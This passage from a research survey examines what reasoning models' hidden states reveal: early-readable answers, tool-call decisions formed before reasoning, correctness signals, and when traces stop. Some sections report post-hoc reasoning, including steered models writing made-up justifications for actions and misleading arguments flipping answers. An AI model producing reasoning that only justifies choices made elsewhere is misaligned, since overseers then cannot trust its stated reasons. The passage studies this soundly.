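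If turning points were more closely linked to the probe's prediction, they would occur just before or after it changed within a trace. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points between consecutive steps, and for turning points within ten steps of them. With R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one, but the researchers found no such relation on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts and 35% of stretches without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond the relation reversed. The results also changed considerably with other windows and thresholds. Neither the probe's prediction nor the text, therefore, consistently changes first.

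In one trace, the text and the probe's prediction did change together. On a question about Python 3, the probe's prediction had shifted toward the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the text identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the prediction both switched.

The probe's confidence is well calibrated for R1, so the researchers also used it for early exit, taking the probe's top choice as the answer. The savings reported in the abstract differ from those in the body.

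| Questions | Saving in the abstract | Saving in the body | Threshold in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | up to 80% | 68% | 95% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30% | 50% | 80% |

Both results in the body retain 97% of R1's accuracy, so a model that was right 90% of the time would fall to about 87%. These figures are more useful than the abstract, which gives no thresholds and describes accuracy only as similar. The method also depends on the questions being multiple choice, with four fixed options, because otherwise the probe could not supply the answer.

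### The word the model is about to write

A probe for the model's final answer may instead be detecting the next candidate the model will mention. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary tests because the final answer is often also the next candidate mentioned. Han and colleagues separated them with two matching probes, one for the next candidate and one for the final answer.

Their main positions come just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and before it has named the right one. Say the candidates are Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve, and the model will eventually answer Cal but is now about to write "Ben". The hidden state should point to Ben if it encodes the coming word, and to Cal if it encodes a decision.

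The two probes have different chance rates. With $K$ candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds with probability $1/K$. The coming name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed with probability $1/(K-1)$. For five candidates these rates are 0.20 and 0.25. Han and colleagues subtract them before comparing the probes:

$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}(\text{next name}) - \frac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(\text{final answer}) - \frac{1}{K}\right].$$

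The chance rates are averages because the number of candidates varies between puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 96.6% for the next name and 22.1% for the final answer, against chance rates of 23.4% and 18.6%. The difference in accuracy above chance was $(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186)$, or about 0.70. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies were 86.7% and 24.0%, and the difference was 0.58.

The probe for the final answer did succeed just before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Someone who tested only the last token before the answer might mistake it for the point where the model decides.

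A probe that was too weak would also fail to detect a real decision. To check for this, Han and colleagues added an artificial final-answer signal to Qwen's hidden states and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose to 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly faint signal of this kind, but it could have missed a fainter one or one in a different form.

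In an exploratory experiment, they replaced the hidden state before one wrong name with the hidden state from before another. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The first result is unsurprising, because the state before a name must help produce that name. The second suggests that the information the probe reads there has little bearing on the final answer. Their main causal test, steering along the probe's direction, failed its own check, so it supports no conclusion.

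These results come from explanations the models wrote with reasoning mode switched off, and only from problems they solved. Han and colleagues also ran a test much closer to *Reasoning Theater* and got the opposite result. They had Qwen3-8B answer MMLU questions with reasoning switched on, and used an attention probe over the whole trace so far. At points where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat its own by 23. Even before the model had referred to any option by letter, the probe for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline.

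The sizes of these two margins can't be compared directly, because the final answer stays the same for the whole trace, while the next letter keeps changing and is harder to predict. But the upcoming word can't explain why the final answer is readable before any letter appears. Han and colleagues do not know what reversed the result, since the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the puzzles.

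They also failed to reproduce the finding that the answer can be read early in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A quarter of the way through its MMLU traces, their probe scored 29.4%, against 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. Their probe used only the latest 64 tokens, whereas the probe in *Reasoning Theater* had access to the whole trace and averaged 64.5% on the same model and benchmark. Some of the early information may be in the question, which the 64-token window didn't reach.

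The final answer can therefore still be read early from the hidden states on multiple-choice questions that a model can partly answer from memory. On problems that take several steps, the evidence suggests that the answer becomes readable late, sometimes only just before the model writes it.

### From a readable answer to a settled one

Unlike probing, forced answering shows what the model would say if it had to stop reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses a version of this test on three open models. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary, and find that the answer stays essentially fixed after it.

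The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23% of the trace's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The analysis excluded problems that the models solved without reasoning, so the text before the boundary had contributed to the answer in these traces. The definition ignores correctness, so a model can reach the boundary with a wrong answer.

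The researchers tested whether the rest of the trace matters by changing some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and forcing a new answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the test exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later text to help it recover, whereas changing numbers after the boundary left the earlier working intact. The model was still using the later text, since altering half of the numbers there changed 28% of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the forced ending may itself push a model into committing. A more direct test would let the model continue from the boundary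 many times and count how often it ends with a different answer.

The difference between having a readable signal and having committed to an answer is clearer in ordinary chat models. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five of them on yes-or-no questions. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a model would say that a sentence contained an anachronism with an AUROC of at least 0.988. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

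The researchers then replaced the reasoning on questions the models had answered correctly. Using three dots instead changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Using a misleading argument changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model. So a misleading argument can change an answer even when that answer is almost perfectly readable before the reasoning starts and the model needs no reasoning to reach it.

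"Default" is a better word for such an answer than "commitment". On recall questions, models often start with a default answer that they rarely change during the trace, and much of the trace may add nothing to it. None of these experiments shows that a model would keep its default when faced with a good objection, and in the Python example the model did not keep it.

### Actions chosen before the reasoning starts

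The decision to call an external tool, such as a search or weather service, may form even earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reasoning models make this decision before they start to reason about it. The study tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks that include requests the available tools can't fulfil.

A linear probe on the last hidden state before the reasoning predicted the model's eventual action with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations, and above 0.95 in three of them. About 5% of the way into the trace, the probe's performance fell, then recovered. Its predictions before the reasoning and at the end of it agreed more than 80% of the time.

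The request itself may explain much of this. Some prompts come with no tools, and one benchmark mixes requests that match a tool with requests that don't. A probe could predict whether the model will call a tool by detecting the kind of request, just as a correctness probe can succeed by detecting how hard the question is. A stricter test would use requests on which the same model sometimes calls a tool and sometimes doesn't.

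Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. They steered with the difference in means between states that preceded tool calls and states that did not. The table gives the share of 100 test cases in which the action flipped at the highest steering strength.

| Model and benchmark | Towards a tool call | Away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
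| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A vector of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task did not flip any actions, so the effect is specific to the direction. When the action did flip, the trace often contained a made-up justification. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally answered that it couldn't. Under steering, it generated a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

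This shows that a model's reasoning can justify a choice that came from outside the text. It is weaker evidence that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote. Steering also flipped Qwen's actions more easily with reasoning on than off. For added tool calls on When2Call, the rates were 62% and 29%. If the trace only justified an earlier decision, reasoning should not have made that decision easier to change. Steering may have been more effective with reasoning on because it acted on many more tokens. Cox and colleagues also steered a reasoning model, along a direction for its yes-or-no answer, but rarely flipped the answer.

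### Readable answers and right answers

On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong in Han and colleagues' test, their probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the right answer 12% of the time. An early, confident reading of the final answer is therefore useful for early exit mainly because the models are usually right.

Some hidden states lead to right answers, even when they come from traces that end in wrong answers. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching to look for such states in two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Each model answered the GSM8K problems twice, once step by step and once when told to give only the answer. The researchers copied the hidden state of one token from the step-by-step solution into the last position of the answer-only prompt, let the model continue,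 and checked its answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Right when reasoning step by step | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row counts a problem as solved if any patch works, so the result is less remarkable than it looks. The researchers tried every token at about half of the layers, which gives Llama almost 3,000 chances on a 180-token solution. As a control, they replaced the states in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and about 21% still produced the right answer. The content of the states matters, but with so many attempts, some patches would probably work regardless of content.

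The patches also seldom gave the model a finished answer. The patched model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out its full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer. States from the first quarter of a solution worked best when the model had room to write, but states from the last quarter worked best when it had fewer than 25 tokens. An early state seems to help the model start solving the problem, while a late one is more likely to contain the result.

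Mehrafarin and colleagues found that patches from correct solutions succeeded more often than patches from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one had the higher success rate 82% of the time. This may not be a correctness signal, because the solutions belong to different problems and patches may simply work more often on easy problems.

In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks. They trained linear probes to separate states that gave the right answer when patched in from states that did not. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, although these scores include comparisons between states from different questions. For each question, they then combined the two groups' averages into a direction and turned the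 last state of the answer-only prompt to point along it.

Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved by reasoning step by step. On one arithmetic problem, it had answered −40 directly and 80 after reasoning. With the new direction, it wrote four short lines and reached the right answer, 48.

However, the researchers needed the answer key to build each direction, because they sorted the states by whether the patched model answered correctly. When they averaged the directions over a task and used the average for every question, Llama's accuracy was again 46%. The experiment shows that a state leading to the right answer usually exists, but not that the model can tell which of its states would lead there.

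## Whether models stop thinking when the signal says they are right

Many reasoning traces continue well after the model reaches a right answer. If the model used its correctness signal to decide when to stop, its traces should tend to end soon after that point. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the extra length to models failing to recognise that they have a correct answer. A long trace could also come from a high threshold of certainty for stopping, or from a habit learned in training.

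### How a trace ends

Open reasoning models typically close the trace with a special end-of-thinking token and then write the answer for the user. During generation this token competes with all the others. At every step the network gives each token $y$ in its vocabulary a score $z_y$, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\exp(z_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z_{y'}/T)}.$$

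The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the trace ends only when that is the end-of-thinking token. Under sampling, the trace ends when the model randomly samples that token.

Suppose that after answer C in the invented trace, "Wait" has a probability of 0.5 and the end-of-thinking token 0.2. Greedy decoding continues with "Wait", while sampling ends the trace one time in five. With the same probabilities at three consecutive stopping points, sampling would continue past all three about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). A trace can therefore be long even when the model assigns a fairly high probability to stopping.

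Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, tested what happens when close calls go the other way. At each sentence boundary, their rule compares the end-of-thinking token with the most probable alternative $y^\star$ and ends the trace if

$$\log \frac{\pi(y^\star)}{\pi(\text{end})} \le \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the model stops thinking when the end-of-thinking token has at least 90% of the alternative's probability. Under greedy decoding, this is the same as adding a constant, $\tau T$, to the token's logit. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-32B used 8% fewer reasoning tokens, and its average accuracy barely changed (82.4% without the rule, 82.6% with it). Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 26.5% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.7%. In the larger model, near-ties between stopping and continuing seem to account for little of the reasoning length.

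### The end-of-thinking token late in a trace

*SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracks how the end-of-thinking token ranks against the rest of the vocabulary. In one example, its rank drops past 10,000th and recovers to about 1,000th. It then fluctuates between 100th and 1,000th while the model reasons and rechecks, before climbing steadily to first.

Li and colleagues also cut traces short on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of hard logical and symbolic tasks, and made the models answer. Accuracy levelled off about 60% of the way through the trace, when the token's median rank was still near 1,000. They call this "cognitive lag", meaning the model has effectively solved the problem but is still far from stopping.

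The rank exaggerates the lag because Li and colleagues recorded it at every token. Most tokens fall mid-sentence, where ending the trace would make no sense whatever the model had worked out. The median rank could be near 1,000 even if the model came close to stopping at the end of each intermediate answer.

The plateau is also an average, so it doesn't show that each problem was solved by then. Li and colleagues' stopping rule provides a check by ending the trace at token $t$ if the end-of-thinking token's rank is within $t\,e^{-0.8H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. At token 500, the end-of-thinking token must rank in about the top 225 if $H = 1$, but in about the top 45 if $H = 3$.

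| Model (full trace → SyncThink) | BBH accuracy | GPQA accuracy | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 → 63.0% | 30.3 → 38.4% | 61.2 → 62.0% | 2,141 → 671 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 85.3 → 83.8% | 43.4 → 47.0% | 75.9 → 75.5% | 2,136 → 969 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.3 → 67.7% | 24.2 → 33.8% | 59.7 → 60.0% | 2,499 → 922 |

On BBH, the benchmark that showed the lag, stopping early lowered scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points, so some of those problems were evidently not yet solved when the reasoning stopped. Large gains on GPQA's graduate-level science questions offset these losses in the averages, but those gains may be due to the token limit. Full traces on GPQA averaged more than 5,000 tokens under a limit of 8,192, so many probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

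*The Evolution of Thought* (2025) reports that the end-of-thinking token's rank rises quickly as the reasoning nears completion, but that the token usually reaches first place only after several more rounds. It is less clear what causes the rise. *ThinkRouter* (2026) reports that the token tends to appear when the probability of the most likely next token drops or stays low, so certainty about the next word is a poor guide to whether a model is about to stop. The model may still be confident in its answer when that probability is low, since many different words can follow a finished sentence.

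### How far traces run past a right answer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured the overrun directly by dividing the position of the first step containing the right answer by the total number of steps. If each paragraph of the invented trace counts as a step, the right answer first appears in step 2 of 3, so the ratio is 0.67. On MATH-500, all three models they tested continued past the right answer in more than half of the samples. Qwen3-8B did no better on this measure than a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model.

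The ratio counts the problem as finished at the first mention of the right answer, even if that mention is tentative. It also covers only traces that ended correctly, so it doesn't measure how often the extra steps led to a wrong final answer.

Studies that pick the stopping point in hindsight suggest that models lose a lot of accuracy by reasoning past a correct answer. Song and colleagues forced an answer at every sentence boundary of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces and used the answer key to choose the best one. Accuracy rose by 8% on average, with 72% fewer reasoning tokens. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports a gain of 23.3 points on one benchmark for R1-VL, a visual reasoning model, when its traces stop at the first correct step. But each trace gets dozens of chances in these tests, and a lucky guess at any of them counts as a success.

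Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve MATH-500 problems and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In 379 traces, the model answered correctly within the first 2,048 tokens. They sampled four new continuations of each of these traces from the point where it first did so, which meant the choice of point did not depend on how the trace turned out.

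Continuing after a right answer lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a perfect rule, which used the answer key to stop each trace at its best checkpoint, raised accuracy by only 1.8 points with this model and 2.5 with a 7-billion-parameter one. It did save 39% of the tokens. For these models, continuing after a right answer mostly wastes computation and only occasionally causes errors.

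Continuing to reason can also help the model recover from a false claim. At 90 of the same points, the researchers inserted a sentence that claimed the earlier work contained an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, which is almost as often as without the false claim.

### Searching for a better stopping point

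Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning models "implicitly know the appropriate time to stop thinking" and that ordinary sampling hides this. Their evidence comes from a search that develops several traces at once. With a width of $m$, the search extends each of $m$ partial traces by its $2m$ most probable next tokens, then keeps the $m$ results with the highest average log-probability,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

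where $k$ is the number of tokens so far. For comparison, a second version keeps the traces whose newest token is most probable and ignores the earlier ones. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 problems, with a width of four and with the search ending as soon as the end-of-thinking token appears among the candidates.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
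| Search by newest token | 79% | 2,129 |
| Search by whole-trace average | 92% | 2,609 |

In wider searches that scored paths by their average probability over the whole trace, the end-of-thinking token consistently ranked first when it appeared among the candidates. It ranked lower in searches that scored paths by the newest token alone. So on the paths with the highest overall probability, stopping is clearly the most probable next step.

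This is good evidence that the model can produce short, correct traces, but weak evidence about what happens in an ordinary trace, because the search compares alternatives that are never available together when the model writes a single trace. The baseline is also easy to beat, because sampling at temperature 1 with a limit of 10,000 tokens makes both mistakes and unfinished traces more likely.

The same researchers then used a version of the search during reinforcement learning, where it supplied two of every eight practice solutions. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on MATH-500 shrank from 4,882 tokens to 2,915, and its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.8%. The same training without the search shortened traces to 3,907 tokens and raised accuracy to 83.6%. Training can therefore remove part of the overrun without reducing accuracy, but these results don't show whether the model had been using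 a correctness signal.

### Confidence and the value of going on

Knowing whether a model's confidence carries the right information helps answer that question. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) collected 480 traces from Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B on the AIME 2024 problems. They cut each trace before every "Wait" and had the model complete a sentence giving its final answer. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If the answer "24" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$.

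To measure the value of going on, they scored each point by

$$U_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{final answer right}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{trial answer right}],$$

which is 1 if further reasoning repaired the answer, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 otherwise. The average gain fell sharply as confidence rose and was small once confidence was high. Yet after first reaching a confidence of 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and in many traces more than 10,000.

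So the model's own probabilities contain information about the value of continuing, and the model often continues anyway. But this sample includes only points just before a "Wait", where the model continued, so it can't show whether the model was more likely to stop at confident points than at doubtful ones.

The researchers next trained four models only to predict this confidence. Each training example consisted of a partial trace, a fixed phrase introducing the model's confidence, and a percentage. Only the percentage counted towards the loss, so the training did not reward short traces or teach the models when to stop. The trained models then generated answers as usual, without stating any confidence.

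Across five benchmarks, the models' output became 10 to 19% shorter, and average accuracy did not change significantly. A comparison on AIME 2024 problems shows that the content of the labels mattered.

| Training label | Gemma-4-E2B, change in tokens | Nemotron, change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer is right | +5.9% | −2.9% |
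| Confidence, shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |

Learning to predict confidence changes how long a model reasons, which suggests that confidence prediction and reasoning length depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. The shares of tokens spent on verification and on other kinds of reasoning stayed nearly the same after training. This fits poorly with the natural explanation that the trained models stop once they are confident, because dropping mainly the last few rechecks should have reduced verification more than the rest. Labels for correctness also worked much worse than labels for confidence, which is surprising if correctness is what the models need to learn.

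### Wrong traces and outside stopping rules

Much of the excess length comes from traces that end in wrong answers. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026), correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. At those lengths, a model that solved 60% of its problems would use about 58% of its tokens on incorrect traces, where it may never reach a right answer to recognise.

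Confidence typically climbs early and stays high in correct traces, while it fluctuates in incorrect ones. Over a long trace, however, it tends to rise even when the answer is wrong, so high confidence late in a trace is weaker evidence of a correct answer than high confidence early on.

The researchers built a stopping rule, CoDE-Stop, around this difference. It ends the trace if confidence passes a threshold, or if signs of instability have accumulated past a limit. A point counts as unstable when

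$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence at that point and $c_{i-1}$ the confidence at the previous one. A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 counts, since $1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't, since $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$. Early instability carries more weight. The rule used 25 to 50% fewer tokens than full traces, partly by giving up on attempts that were going nowhere.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) also combines an upper threshold for confident answers with a lower one for stalled attempts. It sets both on problems with known answers, so that errors caused by stopping stay below a rate the user chooses.

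DEER, an earlier and simpler method, stops reasoning when the model's confidence in a trial answer passes a fixed threshold. In the confidence-training study, a threshold of 0.95 halved Nemotron's tokens but cut its average accuracy from 64.1% to 48.7%. Most of the loss came from programming tasks, where a trial answer of at most 16 tokens gives little information about a whole program. On grade-school mathematics, the rule saved 36% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Like probe-based early exit, confidence-based stopping rules show that someone outside the model can use its confidence to decide when to stop it.

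### When another check is worth making

A model that uses its correctness signal may still demand near certainty before it stops. A simple calculation shows when that is reasonable. Let $c$ be the chance that the current answer is right. Suppose one more check repairs a share $r$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones. The chance of being right after the check is $c(1-s) + (1-c)r$, so the check changes it by

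$$r(1-c) - sc,$$

which is positive as long as

$$c < \frac{r}{r+s}.$$

If a check repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones, the limit is $0.40/0.41$, or about 97.6%.

| Chance of being right now | After one more check | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.20% | +7.20 |
| 90% | 93.10% | +3.10 |
| 95% | 96.05% | +1.05 |
| 99% | 98.41% | −0.59 |

A model rewarded only for accuracy should keep checking an answer that has a 90% chance of being right, even if it estimates that chance perfectly. Early exit at a threshold of 0.9 did not reduce accuracy, which is some evidence against the invented rates. It is not decisive, because for answers with a 95% chance of being right, the predicted gain from a check is only about five problems in 500, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

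The case for continuing depends heavily on the two rates. Zhou, Rong and Lin's loss of 3.6 points covers the whole remaining trace, not a single check. Using it for $s$ and keeping $r$ at 40% lowers the limit to 92%. Cheng and colleagues found that unsteered models corrected only 16 to 17% of wrong answers, even on problems they could solve. Using that figure for $r$ as well lowers the limit to about 82%. These rates come from different models and problems, so 82% isn't an estimate for any of them.

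The case for checking again weakens further with each check. An error that survives one check is probably the kind that the next check will also miss, so $r$ should fall each time. Wanting to be 97.6% sure could justify a second or third look at an answer, but it is a weak reason to restate the same answer eight times.

Tokens also cost money. If a check costs as much as two points of accuracy are worth, the limit in the original example drops from 97.6% to 92.7%. Zhou, Rong and Lin define the value of continuing as the chance that the final answer will be right, minus the chance that the current one is, minus the cost of the expected tokens. A correctness signal provides only the chance that the current answer is right. If two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right, stopping raises expected accuracy for the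 first trace and lowers it for the second.

### Telling a high standard from an ignored signal

The two explanations predict different relations between the signal and the probability of the end-of-thinking token after an intermediate answer. If the model does not use the signal, this probability should not vary with the signal when the problem and the position in the trace are held fixed. If the model uses the signal but stops only when it indicates near certainty, the probability should stay low over most of the signal's range and rise steeply near the top.

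The weak correlation that Cheng and colleagues found between stated confidence and stopping doesn't settle whether models act on their confidence. A model that stops only above a high confidence threshold would also show a weak correlation, because most differences in confidence would fall below the threshold. To test for this, researchers would need to compare answers with a 90 to 100% chance of being right, and current probes are barely precise enough. Zhang and colleagues' probe for Llama-8B on MATH had a calibration error of 0.03, which is larger than the difference between 95% and 97.6%. It would also help to record the probability of the token that ends thinking instead of whether the trace ended, since a single random draw hides most of the information.

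Another test would be to train a model with a small penalty for length and compare where it stops before and after the training. If the model uses its correctness signal to decide when to stop, the penalty should make it stop at a lower level of the signal, so the additional stops should come mainly after answers that are probably right. If it doesn't use the signal, it should become more likely to stop after right and wrong answers alike.

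## How self-verification and backtracking work inside the network

A more direct test of whether a model uses a correctness signal is to trace the signal through the network and switch off the parts that carry it. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small model that plays a number game and checks each attempt as it goes, and gives the clearest account so far of a check that a model acts on.

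### A model that marks its own attempts

In Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the game by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting. In every trace, the trained model tries combinations one at a time, writing each result and then a verdict in brackets, either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it rejected four combinations, including 40 + 14 − 20 = 34, before accepting 40 × 14 / 20 = 28.

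Because the pattern never varies, the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear. They recorded the hidden states just before it and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the verdict would be "this" or "not". After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate.

### From the target number to the verdict

Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and can draw on different earlier tokens. This model has 576 heads across 36 layers. When an attempt was right, 33 heads placed at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt. All but one of these 33 are in layer 22 or earlier.

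Later layers turn the match into a verdict. The output of each layer's MLP is a sum,

$$\sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a fixed vector learned in training and $m_j$ is how strongly the current hidden state activates it. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors closest to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 closest to its "unsolved" direction. They then used the model's output weights to find the words each vector promotes. In the second half of the network, many "solved" vectors promote words such as "success", "yes" and "correctly". Many "unsolved" vectors promote words for failure, often in Chinese.

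The early heads bring in information about the target, which activates the success units, and these make "this" more likely as the next word of the verdict.

Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states in layers 24 to 36 could also flip the model's verdict. With a target of 46, the steered model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" In another case it labeled a wrong result a success, then wrote "No luck" and continued searching. The paper gives only three examples, so it is unclear how reliably this works.

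### Switching off the heads

To test whether the model needs these parts, Lee and colleagues took 300 problems that it had solved and marked as solved. When they switched off the 33 heads, the model almost always rejected its correct solutions and kept searching. They then ranked the heads by how strongly their output weights would activate the success units, and switched them off one at a time. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable the check, and the activations of most success units fell to around zero or below.

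Switching off the success units themselves had less effect. The probability of "this" after a correct solution fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives several figures), but "this" remained the most likely word. The model failed more often when the researchers switched off the failure units too, because an inactive unit in this network has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. A failure unit at −0.1 subtracts a little of its vector, which pushes the hidden state towards success.

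The three heads are only part of the mechanism. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, mostly of 8 to 17 heads, that also disabled the check. The test covered only correct solutions, and a model that could no longer read the target might write "not" after every attempt, since most attempts fail. The experiment shows that the model needs these heads to accept a solution, but the heads might only supply the target while other parts make the comparison.

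### Weaker effects in general models

The original Qwen2.5-3B can play the game in the same format after seeing five worked examples. Switching off the heads that attend to the target also disrupted its checking almost every time, counting cases where it rejected a correct solution and accepted it later. Switching off the three layer-17 heads had less effect than in the trained model. Reinforcement learning seems to have concentrated a mechanism that already existed.

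In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, the check was much harder to disable. Switching off the heads selected by the original 10% attention threshold made the check fail completely in only 0.4% of cases and temporarily in 25%. Lowering the threshold to 5% selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads, but switching these off mostly delayed the right verdict. The model would label a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait", recalculate and accept it. Switching off a subset of 351 heads had a stronger effect than switching off all 552, but that is still 18% of the model's heads. This larger model evidently has other ways to reach the verdict.

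### What a comparison can miss

The target is in the prompt, so the Countdown model only has to compare its result with that number and doesn't have to judge correctness without a known answer. In the example above, one of the lines it rejected reads 40 − 14 − 20 = −10, although the result should be 6. The verdict "not 28" was still correct, but an arithmetic error that happened to give 28 would presumably have passed.

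*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that four small models tend to miss errors in worked additions when the same wrong result appears twice. In "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples", the two results disagree, and certain attention heads in the middle layers respond to whether the digits match. If the text gives 16 both times, the digits match and these heads don't signal an error. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly judged about 60% of test pairs when only one result was wrong, but only 12% when both results had the same error.

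All four models predicted the correct result of the sums every time, but they computed it in later layers than the ones that do the checking, so it came too late to help. Adding a hidden state from layer 22 to layer 1 raised Qwen's accuracy on consistent errors by around 81%.

Most mathematics problems don't state the answer in the prompt. Lee and colleagues speculate that checks based on general knowledge use similar directions in the hidden states, but they did not test this. The mechanism behind the signal that Zhang and colleagues' probes detect is therefore still unknown.

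### A backtracking direction in the base model

In Countdown, a failed check leads to the next attempt, but in an ordinary trace the model has to break off its argument. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for what triggers this. They collected traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences that backtrack. They then averaged the hidden states from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average. Those tokens usually fall at the start of the previous sentence, before any "Wait".

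They built this vector twice, once from the reasoning model and once from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model, as it processed the same traces. At layer 10, the cosine similarity between the two was

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert} \approx 0.74.$$

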